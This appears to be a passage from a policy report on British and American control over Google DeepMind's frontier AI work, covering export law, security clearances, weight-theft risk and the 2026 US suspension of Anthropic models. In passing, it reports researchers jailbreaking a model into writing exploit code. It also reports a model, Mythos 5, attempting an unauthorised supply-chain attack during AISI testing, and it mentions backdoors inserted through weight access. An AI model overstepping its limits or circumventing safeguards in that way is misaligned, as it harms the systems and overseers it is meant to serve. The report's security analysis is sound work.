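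Estimates of the London staff vary. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, writes that a proposed union would represent 1,200 people, while Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) gives about 1,000. The forecasting site FutureSearch estimates 1,000 to 2,000 for all of Britain. These numbers may be too low. The company's 2024 accounts include £1.01 billion of staff and related costs, which would be more than £500,000 per person even with 2,000 staff. High salaries and share awards might explain this, or the company may be paying people whom the estimates leave out. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates 4,013 staff worldwide in March 2026. None of these sources shows how many of the London staff are British.

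Google DeepMind's management has been moving to California. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory from Mountain View, and control of Gemini moved there too, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). If the US government wanted to restrict Gemini, it could deal with a manager and a company on its own territory.

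The British government's main agreement is also with the American company. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 11 December 2025, names Google LLC of Mountain View as the other party. Google agrees to give AISI priority technical access to its frontier models and to work with the government on defending British networks. British scientists get priority access to research tools. The memorandum lasts 36 months and is not legally binding, so it could not override an American licence requirement.

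A separate research memorandum with AISI provides for shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. In October 2026 DeepMind also backed a £100 million British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, along with OpenAI and Anthropic (Koopman, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*).

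### What American law reaches

The US government could classify work done in London only if it owned, controlled or commissioned that work. If the Pentagon paid researchers there to improve a model, US officials could classify the results, but not a method the same researchers had developed for Alphabet alone.

Export rules reach further, because the Commerce Department's regulations cover technology that is in the United States or originated there, as well as foreign technology that contains more than a set share of controlled American material. If Google sends a controlled training method from California to London, that is an ordinary export. Showing the method to a visiting British colleague in California is a deemed export to Britain. If someone in the London office then shows it to an Indian colleague, American law treats this as a deemed re-export to India.

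The Commerce Department looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it would treat a researcher who was born in India and later became British as British. Its rules do not treat American green card holders as foreign. Exceptions also let companies abroad share some controlled technology with their regular employees, especially those from close allies. A special restriction like the June letter to Anthropic, which covered all foreign employees, could rule out such exceptions.

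Technology that DeepMind creates in Britain starts outside these rules but can easily come under them. Suppose a London researcher invents a method of a kind that the US controls:

| What happens to the method | American export rules | British export rules |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in London and contains no controlled American technology | They generally do not apply | They generally do not apply |
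| The researcher saves it on a server in California | They apply to the copy in California | The researcher needs a licence if Britain controls the method |
| A colleague in London downloads that copy | This is an export from the United States, so Google may need a licence | They generally do not apply |
| The researcher combines it with controlled American technology in London | They apply if the American share is large enough | They apply only if the result leaves Britain and is on the British list |

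The third case could be common, because engineers in different countries often work on the same code. A method could be sent to the United States and come back under American control the same afternoon its inventor wrote it down.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since rescinded, would have gone further. It could have covered some weights that companies trained abroad, because the chips were made with American technology. If the US government revived that approach, moving training to Waltham Cross might not remove a model from American control.

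### What British law reaches

No British law allows a minister simply to declare a private company's research secret. The government's classifications apply to information that it holds or that contractors handle for it. To restrict DeepMind's other work, ministers would have to use laws that Parliament wrote for different purposes.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for civil servants and government contractors to make damaging disclosures about defence and certain other subjects. An engineer who adapts Gemini for the Ministry of Defence is a government contractor and has to keep the military details secret, while a colleague who works on the consumer version has no such duty. If a minister certifies an agreement between Britain and another government, the Act can also cover people working under it, which would be useful for a joint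 project with the United States.

Under the National Security Act 2023, stealing a trade secret for a foreign power, even a friendly one, can lead to 14 years in prison. In theory, an employee who secretly copied DeepMind's methods for an American agency could be guilty. But the copying is not a crime if the person entitled to decide has agreed to it, and at DeepMind that is ultimately Alphabet. The Act therefore gives Britain no control over what the company does with its own secrets.

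Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block or set conditions on the acquisition of a sensitive company or asset, including source code and know-how. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The Act covers only acquisitions since November 2020, so ministers cannot use it to undo the sale of DeepMind in 2014. They probably could not review the move of Gemini's management to California either, since a change of manager does not transfer shares or assets.

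Ministers might try to review a new transfer of DeepMind's know-how to an American sister company. But the 2024 accounts describe the sister companies as receiving the benefit of the research while DeepMind is still doing it. If the research contracts also give those companies the rights immediately, there may be no later transfer to block.

The Patents Act 1977 lets officials keep a patent application secret if publishing it could harm national security. People living in Britain also need permission to apply for patents on some military or security-sensitive inventions abroad before applying at home. These rules matter less for AI than for radar or engines, because a developer that wants to keep a training method secret usually does not apply for a patent.

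Export control is probably the strongest British power. Ministers could add model weights or training methods to the list of controlled technology without a new Act of Parliament, and London staff would then need a licence to send them to California. But the Export Control Act 2002 forbids ministers to interfere with ordinary scientific communication more than necessary. British rules also generally cover electronic transfers and physical exports, and restrict conversation only where it could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A researcher could therefore probably fly to Mountain View and legally explain a method in person.

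### Clearances for an international staff

The two governments recognise each other's clearances through written assurances, in which each confirms the results of vetting its own people and inspecting its own sites. Before an American agency sent a Secret training method to DeepMind's offices at King's Cross, the British government would have to confirm that the site held a facility security clearance and each recipient a personal one. It would also want to know that uncleared managers in Mountain View could not read the files. The Americans would still need to make a foreign disclosure decision.

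London staff could not normally get American clearances, which are only for US citizens. A foreigner with rare and urgently needed skills can sometimes get a limited access authorisation for a particular contract. It covers material up to Secret, but not intelligence or anything the United States could not release to the person's own country.

British vetting is more open to foreigners, but regular access to Secret material normally requires five years' residence in Britain, and access to Top Secret normally requires ten. A German researcher who moved from Zurich to London in 2024 would probably have to wait until 2029 to see the method. Officials can make exceptions, though they may struggle to check the background of someone who has lived in several countries.

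Even then, the German researcher would also need Washington's consent. DeepMind recruits internationally, so these rules could exclude some of the people who know the most about the model while admitting a recent British graduate with little experience.

### If Washington shuts out the London staff

Excluding London would be the quickest option for the US government. The Commerce Department could send Google a letter like the one Anthropic received, or the Pentagon could make an American workforce a condition of a contract. Google would then cut off the London office's access to the models and code concerned.

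Washington would gain leverage at first, because it could grant licences to selected staff in return for British concessions. Google would lose its London staff's work on the restricted parts of Gemini. If the order covered all foreigners, it would also lose many people in California, perhaps including some who had moved there from London.

The effects in Britain would extend beyond DeepMind's King's Cross office. Google would need American permission to keep giving AISI access to the models, and joint research that depended on them would stop. British scientists might lose AlphaEvolve and the AI co-scientist, two of the tools the memorandum promises them, because both rely on Gemini. They could perhaps keep the WeatherNext forecasting system, which does not rely on Gemini.

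Moving to California would not quickly solve the problem for staff. They would still be foreigners until they got green cards, and even a green card would not qualify them for classified work. Some would change employers. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic is making room for 800 people in London and that OpenAI is expanding there. But an industry-wide order would restrict those offices too, so those who left might do better at a British or European start-up.

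Alphabet could apply for licences, lobby for an exception, or give the London office unrestricted work in biology and other sciences. It might also keep paying everyone and wait. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, and few researchers would resign over an interruption that short. More would resign over a six-month exclusion, because by the time they returned, their colleagues would have replaced the model they had been working on.

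### If cleared staff work in a separate unit

Google could instead build a closed office in London with its own network and admit only people with security clearances. BAE Systems' American subsidiary similarly separates classified work from its British owner, but DeepMind's owner is American and most of the cleared staff would be British.

Washington would keep most of the leverage because it would decide what entered the unit and could end the contract. Britain would have some influence because it would decide who got clearance. The few cleared specialists would be hard to replace and could ask for a lot, including more pay.

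The separation itself would do the most harm to the research. Suppose the unit found that a popular training method made models easier to steal or more likely to deceive their users. Its members could not warn colleagues in the same building, who might spend another six months improving the method. They also could not publish the result or ask an uncleared expert to check it. The unit could still use public research, so information would mostly flow into the unit.

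Some staff would refuse to take part. Steinhorn interviewed organisers who want the union to win a right to refuse certain projects, particularly ones that help armed forces to automate killing. Management says the union may bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. If the union gains recognition through the compulsory procedure, British law limits bargaining to those subjects unless the two sides agree to discuss more. The unions applied on 12 November for official confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny.

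Employees can refuse more simply by not filling in the vetting forms, because officials cannot vet them without those forms. Alphabet could offer bonuses, hire engineers who already have clearance from defence companies, or move the unit to the United States. With each option, it would lose some of the experience that made a London unit worth having.

### If both governments classify the work together

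The British and American governments could agree in advance which parts of a project were secret, who could work on them and where the results could go. Urenco's governments control centrifuge technology this way. British ministers could certify the agreement under the Official Secrets Act, so that London staff had the same legal duties as other government contractors. The talks might start from the defence AI partnership that Business Quarter reported in September.

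Britain would gain the most from this outcome. If the agreement had legal force in the United States, American officials could no longer exclude London just by changing their minds about a licence. London staff would also know before they started work what they were allowed to see. Alphabet would lose some freedom, because either government might be able to stop it from selling a product that used the joint secrets.

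How much research DeepMind had to stop would depend on the list of secrets. If the list covered one military model and the files used to train it, most of DeepMind could carry on. If it covered a training method that Google also used in commercial Gemini, the company would have to remove the method from its products or get permission for every use. Researchers from other countries would need both governments' consent to do classified work, and many would probably transfer to open projects.

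Alphabet would have good reason to demand compensation and a guarantee that its commercial business could continue. It could also refuse the contract, or have its American staff do the most valuable work before the agreement took effect. The governments could reduce that risk by consulting the company early and keeping the list short. They would still need months to agree on the list, so joint classification is a poor response to an emergency unless somebody has already drafted the terms.

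### If Britain imposes secrecy first

British officials might fear an American cut-off and try to act first. They could add DeepMind's newest methods to the export control list and refuse licences to send them to California. They could also offer DeepMind a classified contract, which would bring the people working on it under the Official Secrets Act.

This would give Britain some leverage for a few weeks. Teams in California would lack whatever London had not yet sent, which might take time to reproduce. But the order could not recover code and weights already on Alphabet's machines abroad. Research would probably stop in London sooner than in Mountain View, because Alphabet could withdraw the computers that London needed for its experiments.

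British law might forbid the London staff to email a method to their own manager, while their employer told them to stop working on it. Those with British clearances could move to a government project, if it had enough computers to be worth joining. Others could accept a transfer to California, and Britain could do little to stop them from taking their expertise with them. Alphabet could challenge the order in court as broader than the export law allows, or reduce its investment in Britain.

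Washington might also retaliate. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes a warning from the US embassy that a British ban would burden American technology companies. An order that kept an American company's research from its headquarters would provoke a much stronger reaction. Threatening such an order might be more useful than issuing it, particularly if Britain made the threat privately and asked for joint classification instead.

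### How much bargaining power Britain has

The case for British leverage rests on DeepMind's London researchers, whose skills are scarce. Steinhorn reports that the company has avoided layoffs for years because it worries about departures. Alphabet paid the British company more than £1 billion for research in 2024, which it probably would not have done if staff in California could easily replace the work. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, said that AI sovereignty meant "greater control and greater leverage" (The National, 2026). DeepMind was one of the few things in Britain that could make that claim plausible for frontier AI.

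Others think the leverage is mostly an illusion. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 5* (2024) treats DeepMind as evidence that Britain has failed to compete at the frontier without American patronage. Sackley similarly argues that the 2025 US–UK technology deal, which encourages American companies to build data centres in Britain, makes the country "useful, not independent". Keegan McBride, director of science and technology at the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, told PoliticsHome that talent, universities and start-ups were not enough, and that Britain also had to build technologies that other countries depended on.

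The sceptics are closer to the truth about Gemini. Alphabet owns the company, the computers and apparently most of the rights to the research, and it has now moved control of the model to California. The researchers' ability to resign gives them leverage over Alphabet, but it gives the British government much less, because those who leave can go to another American company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes researchers moving rapidly between rival laboratories, so the government cannot count on the same group staying.

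But Britain can have some influence even if it can't run Gemini alone. It can offer Alphabet cleared staff, a lawful way to keep working in London and AISI's help in testing its models. It can also make a sudden exclusion expensive. Britain could reasonably trade these for a promise of notice or a joint project, though probably not for the weights of a classified American model.

Britain's bargaining position is likely to weaken if more of Gemini's development follows its managers to California, so the government would do better to negotiate before its memorandum with Google expires, around December 2028. It could ask Google to promise to tell it promptly, as far as American law permits, about any American order that affects London staff. It could also ask Google to commit to a plan for keeping British hospitals and government departments supplied while the two governments talk.

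## Keeping a shared model secure

Each extra copy of a classified model's weights adds to the risk of theft. Suppose that any site holding the weights has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing them to a thief, an illustrative figure because nobody knows the real one. Over five years, the risk of a theft from that site would be about 10 per cent.

If three allies each add a site with the same yearly risk, and thefts at different sites are independent, the weights are exposed for twenty site-years instead of five. The risk of at least one theft rises to about 33 per cent. For *n* sites, a yearly risk *p* per site and *t* years, the risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

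Different assumptions, all equally illustrative, change the answer a great deal:

| Arrangement | Assumed yearly risk | Risk of theft over five years |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 2% | 10% |
| One site, and three allies with hosted access | 2% at the site, plus 0.2% for each ally | 12% |
| Four sites with a shared weakness | 1% from a flaw that exposes all four, plus 1% at each site | 22% |
| Four independent sites | 2% at each site | 33% |
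| Four independent sites, one of them badly protected | 1% at three sites, 10% at the fourth | 49% |

Hosted access adds little to the risk because the ally never holds the weights. But it adds users, and an attacker who steals a user's password could try to get from the ally's account into the host's computers. The calculation also leaves out the theft of the model's answers.

For a given level of risk at each site, a shared weakness, such as a flaw in a chip that every site uses, lowers the total risk that the model is stolen, because some of the thefts would have the same cause. But the governments might have to shut down every copy at once to fix the flaw.

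Unequal security matters most. In the last row, making the three good sites perfectly secure would only reduce the risk from 49 to 41 per cent, while bringing the fourth site up to their standard would reduce it to 18 per cent. An American agency should therefore worry less about how many allies have the weights than about which ally protects them worst. It should also consider how long the secret needs to last. If a newer model made this one nearly worthless after a year, four sites with a 2 per cent annual risk each would have only an 8 per cent chance of losing it in that year.

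### Four insiders

The case against sharing often assumes that allies are the weaker link. Two Canadian and two American cases give this claim mixed support.

Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in 2007 and offered to sell secrets. For more than four years he copied intelligence reports at work, carried them out on a memory stick and sent them to Russia for about $3,000 a month. Much of the material came from the United States, Britain and Australia, through a network the allies shared. Police arrested him in January 2012, reportedly after a tip from the FBI, and a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

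Cameron Ortis ran an intelligence unit in Canada's national police force, with access to Five Eyes material. In 2015 he sent secret information to people whom the police and their foreign partners were investigating, including Vincent Ramos, whose company sold encrypted phones to criminals. Investigators found Ortis's emails on Ramos's laptop after American agents arrested Ramos in 2018. Police arrested Ortis the next year. He said he had been running a secret operation, but a jury convicted him in 2023, and he received a 14-year sentence.

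In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of documents about American and allied surveillance. A congressional committee later put the number he had taken at 1.5 million, though journalists published only a small part of them. The British government told a court that one journalist's partner had been carrying about 58,000 British intelligence documents from the collection.

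Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secrets in an online chat group from 2022 until his arrest in April 2023. The secrets included assessments of the war in Ukraine and intelligence about American allies. Supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need, but failed to report it properly. He received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

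Delisle's case supports American officials who want to restrict sharing, since he could not have sold American reports that Canada had never received. American investigations also helped expose both Canadians, which strengthens those officials' argument. But Snowden compromised British secrets on a far larger scale, so Britain has as much reason to ask how the United States protects shared material. Some of the documents Teixeira posted were marked NOFORN, so withholding them from allied officials had not prevented an American from leaking them.

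Four well-known cases offer some evidence of how leaks happen, but they cannot show which country has more leaks per person with a clearance. The United States has millions of cleared people and Canada far fewer, so two cases each might even suggest that Canada did worse. All four men had authorised access, and at least three of them copied material for months or years without anyone stopping them. The same was true of Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos and A. Q. Khan at Almelo. The security of a shared model therefore depends less on the nationality of the staff than on how many of them can copy the weights and whether anyone would notice.

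### RAND's five security levels

The most common scale for describing how well a developer protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The levels draw on interviews with 32 experts.

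| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and a record of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on guarded servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
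| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Extreme isolation of the weights |

RAND defines SL4 as security that should withstand the kind of attack leading states can mount more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 as security that should withstand the effort they reserve for the handful of targets they want most. A classified frontier model would probably be one of those targets.

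Limits on outgoing data are useful because model weights are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the only cable out of its room carries one megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to send the weights out. The same cable is fast enough for a steady stream of written answers. A memory stick like Delisle's would bypass the cable, so guards must also keep portable devices out of the room.

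Developers fall well short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would not reliably stop a state. It also describes how outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release, through access the company had given a contractor. When another blog post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compared the companies, Google DeepMind's published plans went no higher than SL4, and Anthropic was the only developer that said it aimed to protect its weights from states. The post expressed doubt that Anthropic would be ready in time.

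If the SL3 estimate is right, an allied intelligence agency could protect the model better than the company that built it. GCHQ, for example, has decades of experience with cleared staff and isolated networks. But it may have less experience running large clusters of AI chips, and a building that is secure enough to store documents is not necessarily secure enough to house a data centre.

### What the highest level would require

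Security specialists from AI companies, government and data centres are trying to turn SL5 into a working standard. Their draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It is designed to defend against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the help of a state.

Under the draft, the weights sit in an enclave, a small, tightly controlled part of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only approved, digitally signed software may run there. Each enclave must be in a single building. Other sites can join the wider network through encrypted links, but each must meet all the requirements. Each link needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Nobody may enter the sensitive areas alone.

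These rules would make each request in the running case harder to grant. The British agency could not reach the model over the internet. In 2024, RAND did not think it feasible to use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The agency would need a terminal in a British building that met the whole standard. Even this might not be enough, because Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against such an attacker. The two governments could accept SL4 for hosted access, or the British could send files to the United States on encrypted drives and wait for the answers. The delay would be tolerable for a monthly review of British networks, but during an attack the answers would come too late to be useful.

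The Australian agency would need its own enclave, and couriers would probably have to bring the weights on encrypted drives. Even a sealed computer would have to be kept in a secure building. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design their protections to withstand physical attack. An Australian insider with enough time and equipment might therefore be able to extract the weights from a machine built with such chips.

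Better hardware may become available. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from government, industry and research what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until a protected part of the chip uses it, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, and the paper acknowledges that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations. This is a reason for caution about the paper's call for more testing and audits, but less so about its hardware rankings.

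The London laboratory wants the training method, which is much easier to steal than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give away some methods. It proposes five levels of protection similar to those for weights. Every level relies mainly on dividing the knowledge so that few people know a whole method. The top two levels could require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. A laboratory that accepted these measures would struggle to use the method in its commercial research.

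### Access for outside testers

Most requests for access will be for less than a full copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, RUSI, 2026) sorts access into three levels. A tester with black-box access can question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets the tester see part of the model's inner workings, and may let them retrain it on new examples. White-box access includes the weights and the training data.

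Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access contributes to different risks. They rate querying the model as a medium risk for theft, because its answers can help train a copy, and reading the weights as a high risk. Permission to change the weights is the most dangerous overall, since an attacker could remove safeguards or add a hidden backdoor that affects every later user. Access to training data carries a high risk that someone could rebuild the model's abilities, and this risk applies directly to the London laboratory.

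These ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from counting thefts, so they should not go into the earlier formula as probabilities. Google supported the project. The framework covers private testers rather than governments, but its controls would also suit an allied agency. The developer would limit access to one task, record each session and make passwords expire automatically. The tester would accept security screening and promise to report any breach.

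Such controls might have prevented the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave the model to approved researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards for its tests, which it runs alongside its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

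Testers also have to protect their systems from the model. In October 2026 AISI published an investigation of an incident in its own work in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised software supply-chain attack. The draft SL5 standard treats a misbehaving model as a kind of disloyal insider but does not yet include specific defences against such a model. Before an ally receives a model that is good at hacking, it should therefore show that it can contain the model as well as protect it from spies.

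### Inspecting an ally's site

An ally's promise to meet a security standard means little unless someone checks that it does. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. For the strictest version of such a system for AI, they suggest audits, site visits, regular reports and attempts by government hackers to break in. They also want protection for employees who report problems. Their proposals are for American developers, but most would work at an allied site too.

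Choosing the inspector is harder. Under the draft SL5 standard, the company's own security officer approves its buildings. Self-approval would be too weak for a copy held abroad, because an agency that wants to keep using a model has a reason to overlook its own failings. The ally's national security authority could carry out the routine checks, as it already does for other American secrets. But in Australia the main experts on securing government networks work for the Australian Signals Directorate, which might also be the agency using the model.

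A joint team would be better. American and Australian specialists could inspect the building and try to steal a harmless dummy file the same size as the weights, while the original developer's engineers checked the machines and software, which they know best. The general security agreements already allow each side's experts to visit the other, so the governments would mainly need to agree on how often the team came and how far its tests could go. Surprise visits would be the most useful but probably the hardest to negotiate.

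Part of the inspection could be automatic. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden tampering with models, describes comparing a deployed model's weights with the signed fingerprint of an approved copy. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole file, and changing even one number in the weights produces a different code. This would reveal tampering but not theft, because copying the weights doesn't change them. To look for extra copies, inspectors would have to compare records of outgoing data, count storage drives and question staff. If the Australians retrained the model for their own use, the governments would have to approve a new fingerprint.

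Australia could object that the inspections would expose its secrets, because American officials could learn whom it was watching from a record of every question its analysts asked. The inspectors could instead see how much data left the enclave and when, while Australian security officers checked what the data contained. The inspectors could then detect large thefts without seeing every Australian operation, though they might miss someone who leaked a few valuable answers.

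Inspection should also go both ways. When the British agency sends records of its networks to an American host, British officials need to know who can read them, and the Snowden disclosures gave them good reason to ask. Reciprocal visits would let them find out, and might make the British and Australian governments more willing to accept American visits.

The governments should agree on the penalties before the first visit. Mitch and colleagues suggest a plan to correct the fault, followed by suspension if the problem continues. If an ally holds the weights and ignores a suspension, the US agency's main threat would be to withhold updates and the next model.

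## When the supplying government withdraws access

In 2026 the US government twice interrupted its allies' access to American frontier models, although no ally appears to have mishandled one. In June it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, the British testing institute, until American agencies had examined them. The models were all commercial and unclassified. The government reversed both decisions within weeks.

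### The June shutdown

The US government began with a voluntary scheme, set out in the White House order of 2 June. Under the scheme, developers could give agencies access to a model up to 30 days before "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. According to Chatham House, an earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days before lobbying shortened the period. The order lists American beneficiaries, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but does not mention allied governments. President Trump specified that these provisions did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

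A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable, which anyone could buy, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cyber security programme. Hospitals, power and water suppliers, and other organisations in more than 15 countries had already used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems. AISI had joined American officials in testing Fable's safeguards before the launch.

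Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found prompts that got Fable to identify software flaws despite the safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive took the matter to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to expect a letter.

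The letter, which required a licence for all foreign users, arrived at 5.21 that afternoon. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A US official told Axios that when Amodei called Lutnick back to say the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, the government wanted a complete shutdown and used a rule about foreigners to get it. Allied users lost access because export law was the quickest tool available, and nobody had to decide that Britain or Australia was untrustworthy.

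### "Trusted partners" at the G7

Three days later, G7 leaders met at Evian in France. Newsday (2026) reported that the dispute had increased European distrust of American dominance in AI. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, several delegations talked to Lutnick and other American officials about widening access to include selected "trusted partners". A diplomatic source quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* said that these could be countries or companies.

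Whether Washington trusts whole countries or individual companies makes a large difference to an ally. If it trusts a country, that country's government can presumably decide which of its hospitals and agencies need the model most. If it trusts companies one at a time, American officials decide, and a British agency may get access later than a British bank.

President Macron said on 17 June that he expected progress within weeks (Reuters, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026), and the leaders promised closer coordination on frontier AI. According to RUSI, however, the European leaders' meeting with Trump and the AI companies did not deal with the directive and settled nothing. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) judged that France had achieved as much as anyone could have expected, but much less than the world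 needed.

Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on 26 June, company by company. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, so a Canadian engineer at a listed American power company could use Mythos again, but a Canadian power company could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

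### The controls lifted, with conditions

On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times report that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in its models and deal with them, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

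Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, and said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The company promised American agencies earlier access to important models, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for their research. None of these commitments gives an allied government anything directly. The new classifier may make allied users somewhat safer, but they also get more refusals of harmless coding requests.

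Fable, which had strong safeguards, returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos, the version most useful for protecting an allied network, returned to Americans first. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners, and Axios wrote on 3 July that nobody knew when or how allied countries would get the company's models.

The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the June settlement contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The settlement was a private agreement between one company and one department. A British hospital that used Fable had no part in it, and would get no more warning than before if the controls returned.

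### Reasons and replies

The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. This is a serious worry about Mythos, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It is a less convincing explanation of what happened to Fable. When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws from Amazon's report, several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify them too. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the single piece of attack code.

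Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside specialists supported it. Axios reports that cybersecurity experts told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

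Officials gave a different account of Anthropic's conduct, saying that the company had not taken the warning seriously and that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body, had rejected its first repairs as inadequate. Anthropic says the same testing body found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one known trick. A government that hears of such a trick on a Friday may not know by that evening how serious it is. That would justify a pause of a few days more easily than one of eighteen.

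Uncertainty also does not explain why the ban applied to Britain and Canada if the danger was China and Russia. The best explanation is probably that a Chinese agent could open an account through a company in London, and Anthropic could not reliably tell that account from a legitimate one. But the agent could also use a company in Ohio, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so a ban based on nationality was a poor way to find spies.

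The legal basis was uncertain too. Lutnick used a power to tell an individual company that it needs a licence, relying on rules about military intelligence in named countries and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power already.

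Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the same question. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and Fable users get answers without seeing the weights or source code. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not treated as an export either, even though people can work backwards from the program to something like its source code. That weakens a reply the department could make, that access amounts to a slow release because a rival can train an imitation on enough answers. On this reasoning, the department has a strong claim to control the weights but a weak one to control hosted access, at least for foreigners in the United States.

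Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had ruled, so it kept its claim to the power to impose them.

Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the legal basis and the criteria (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The lack of review should worry allies more than the legal argument, because Britain's best contacts are at the NSA, the Pentagon and the State Department, and those officials may have had no formal chance to object.

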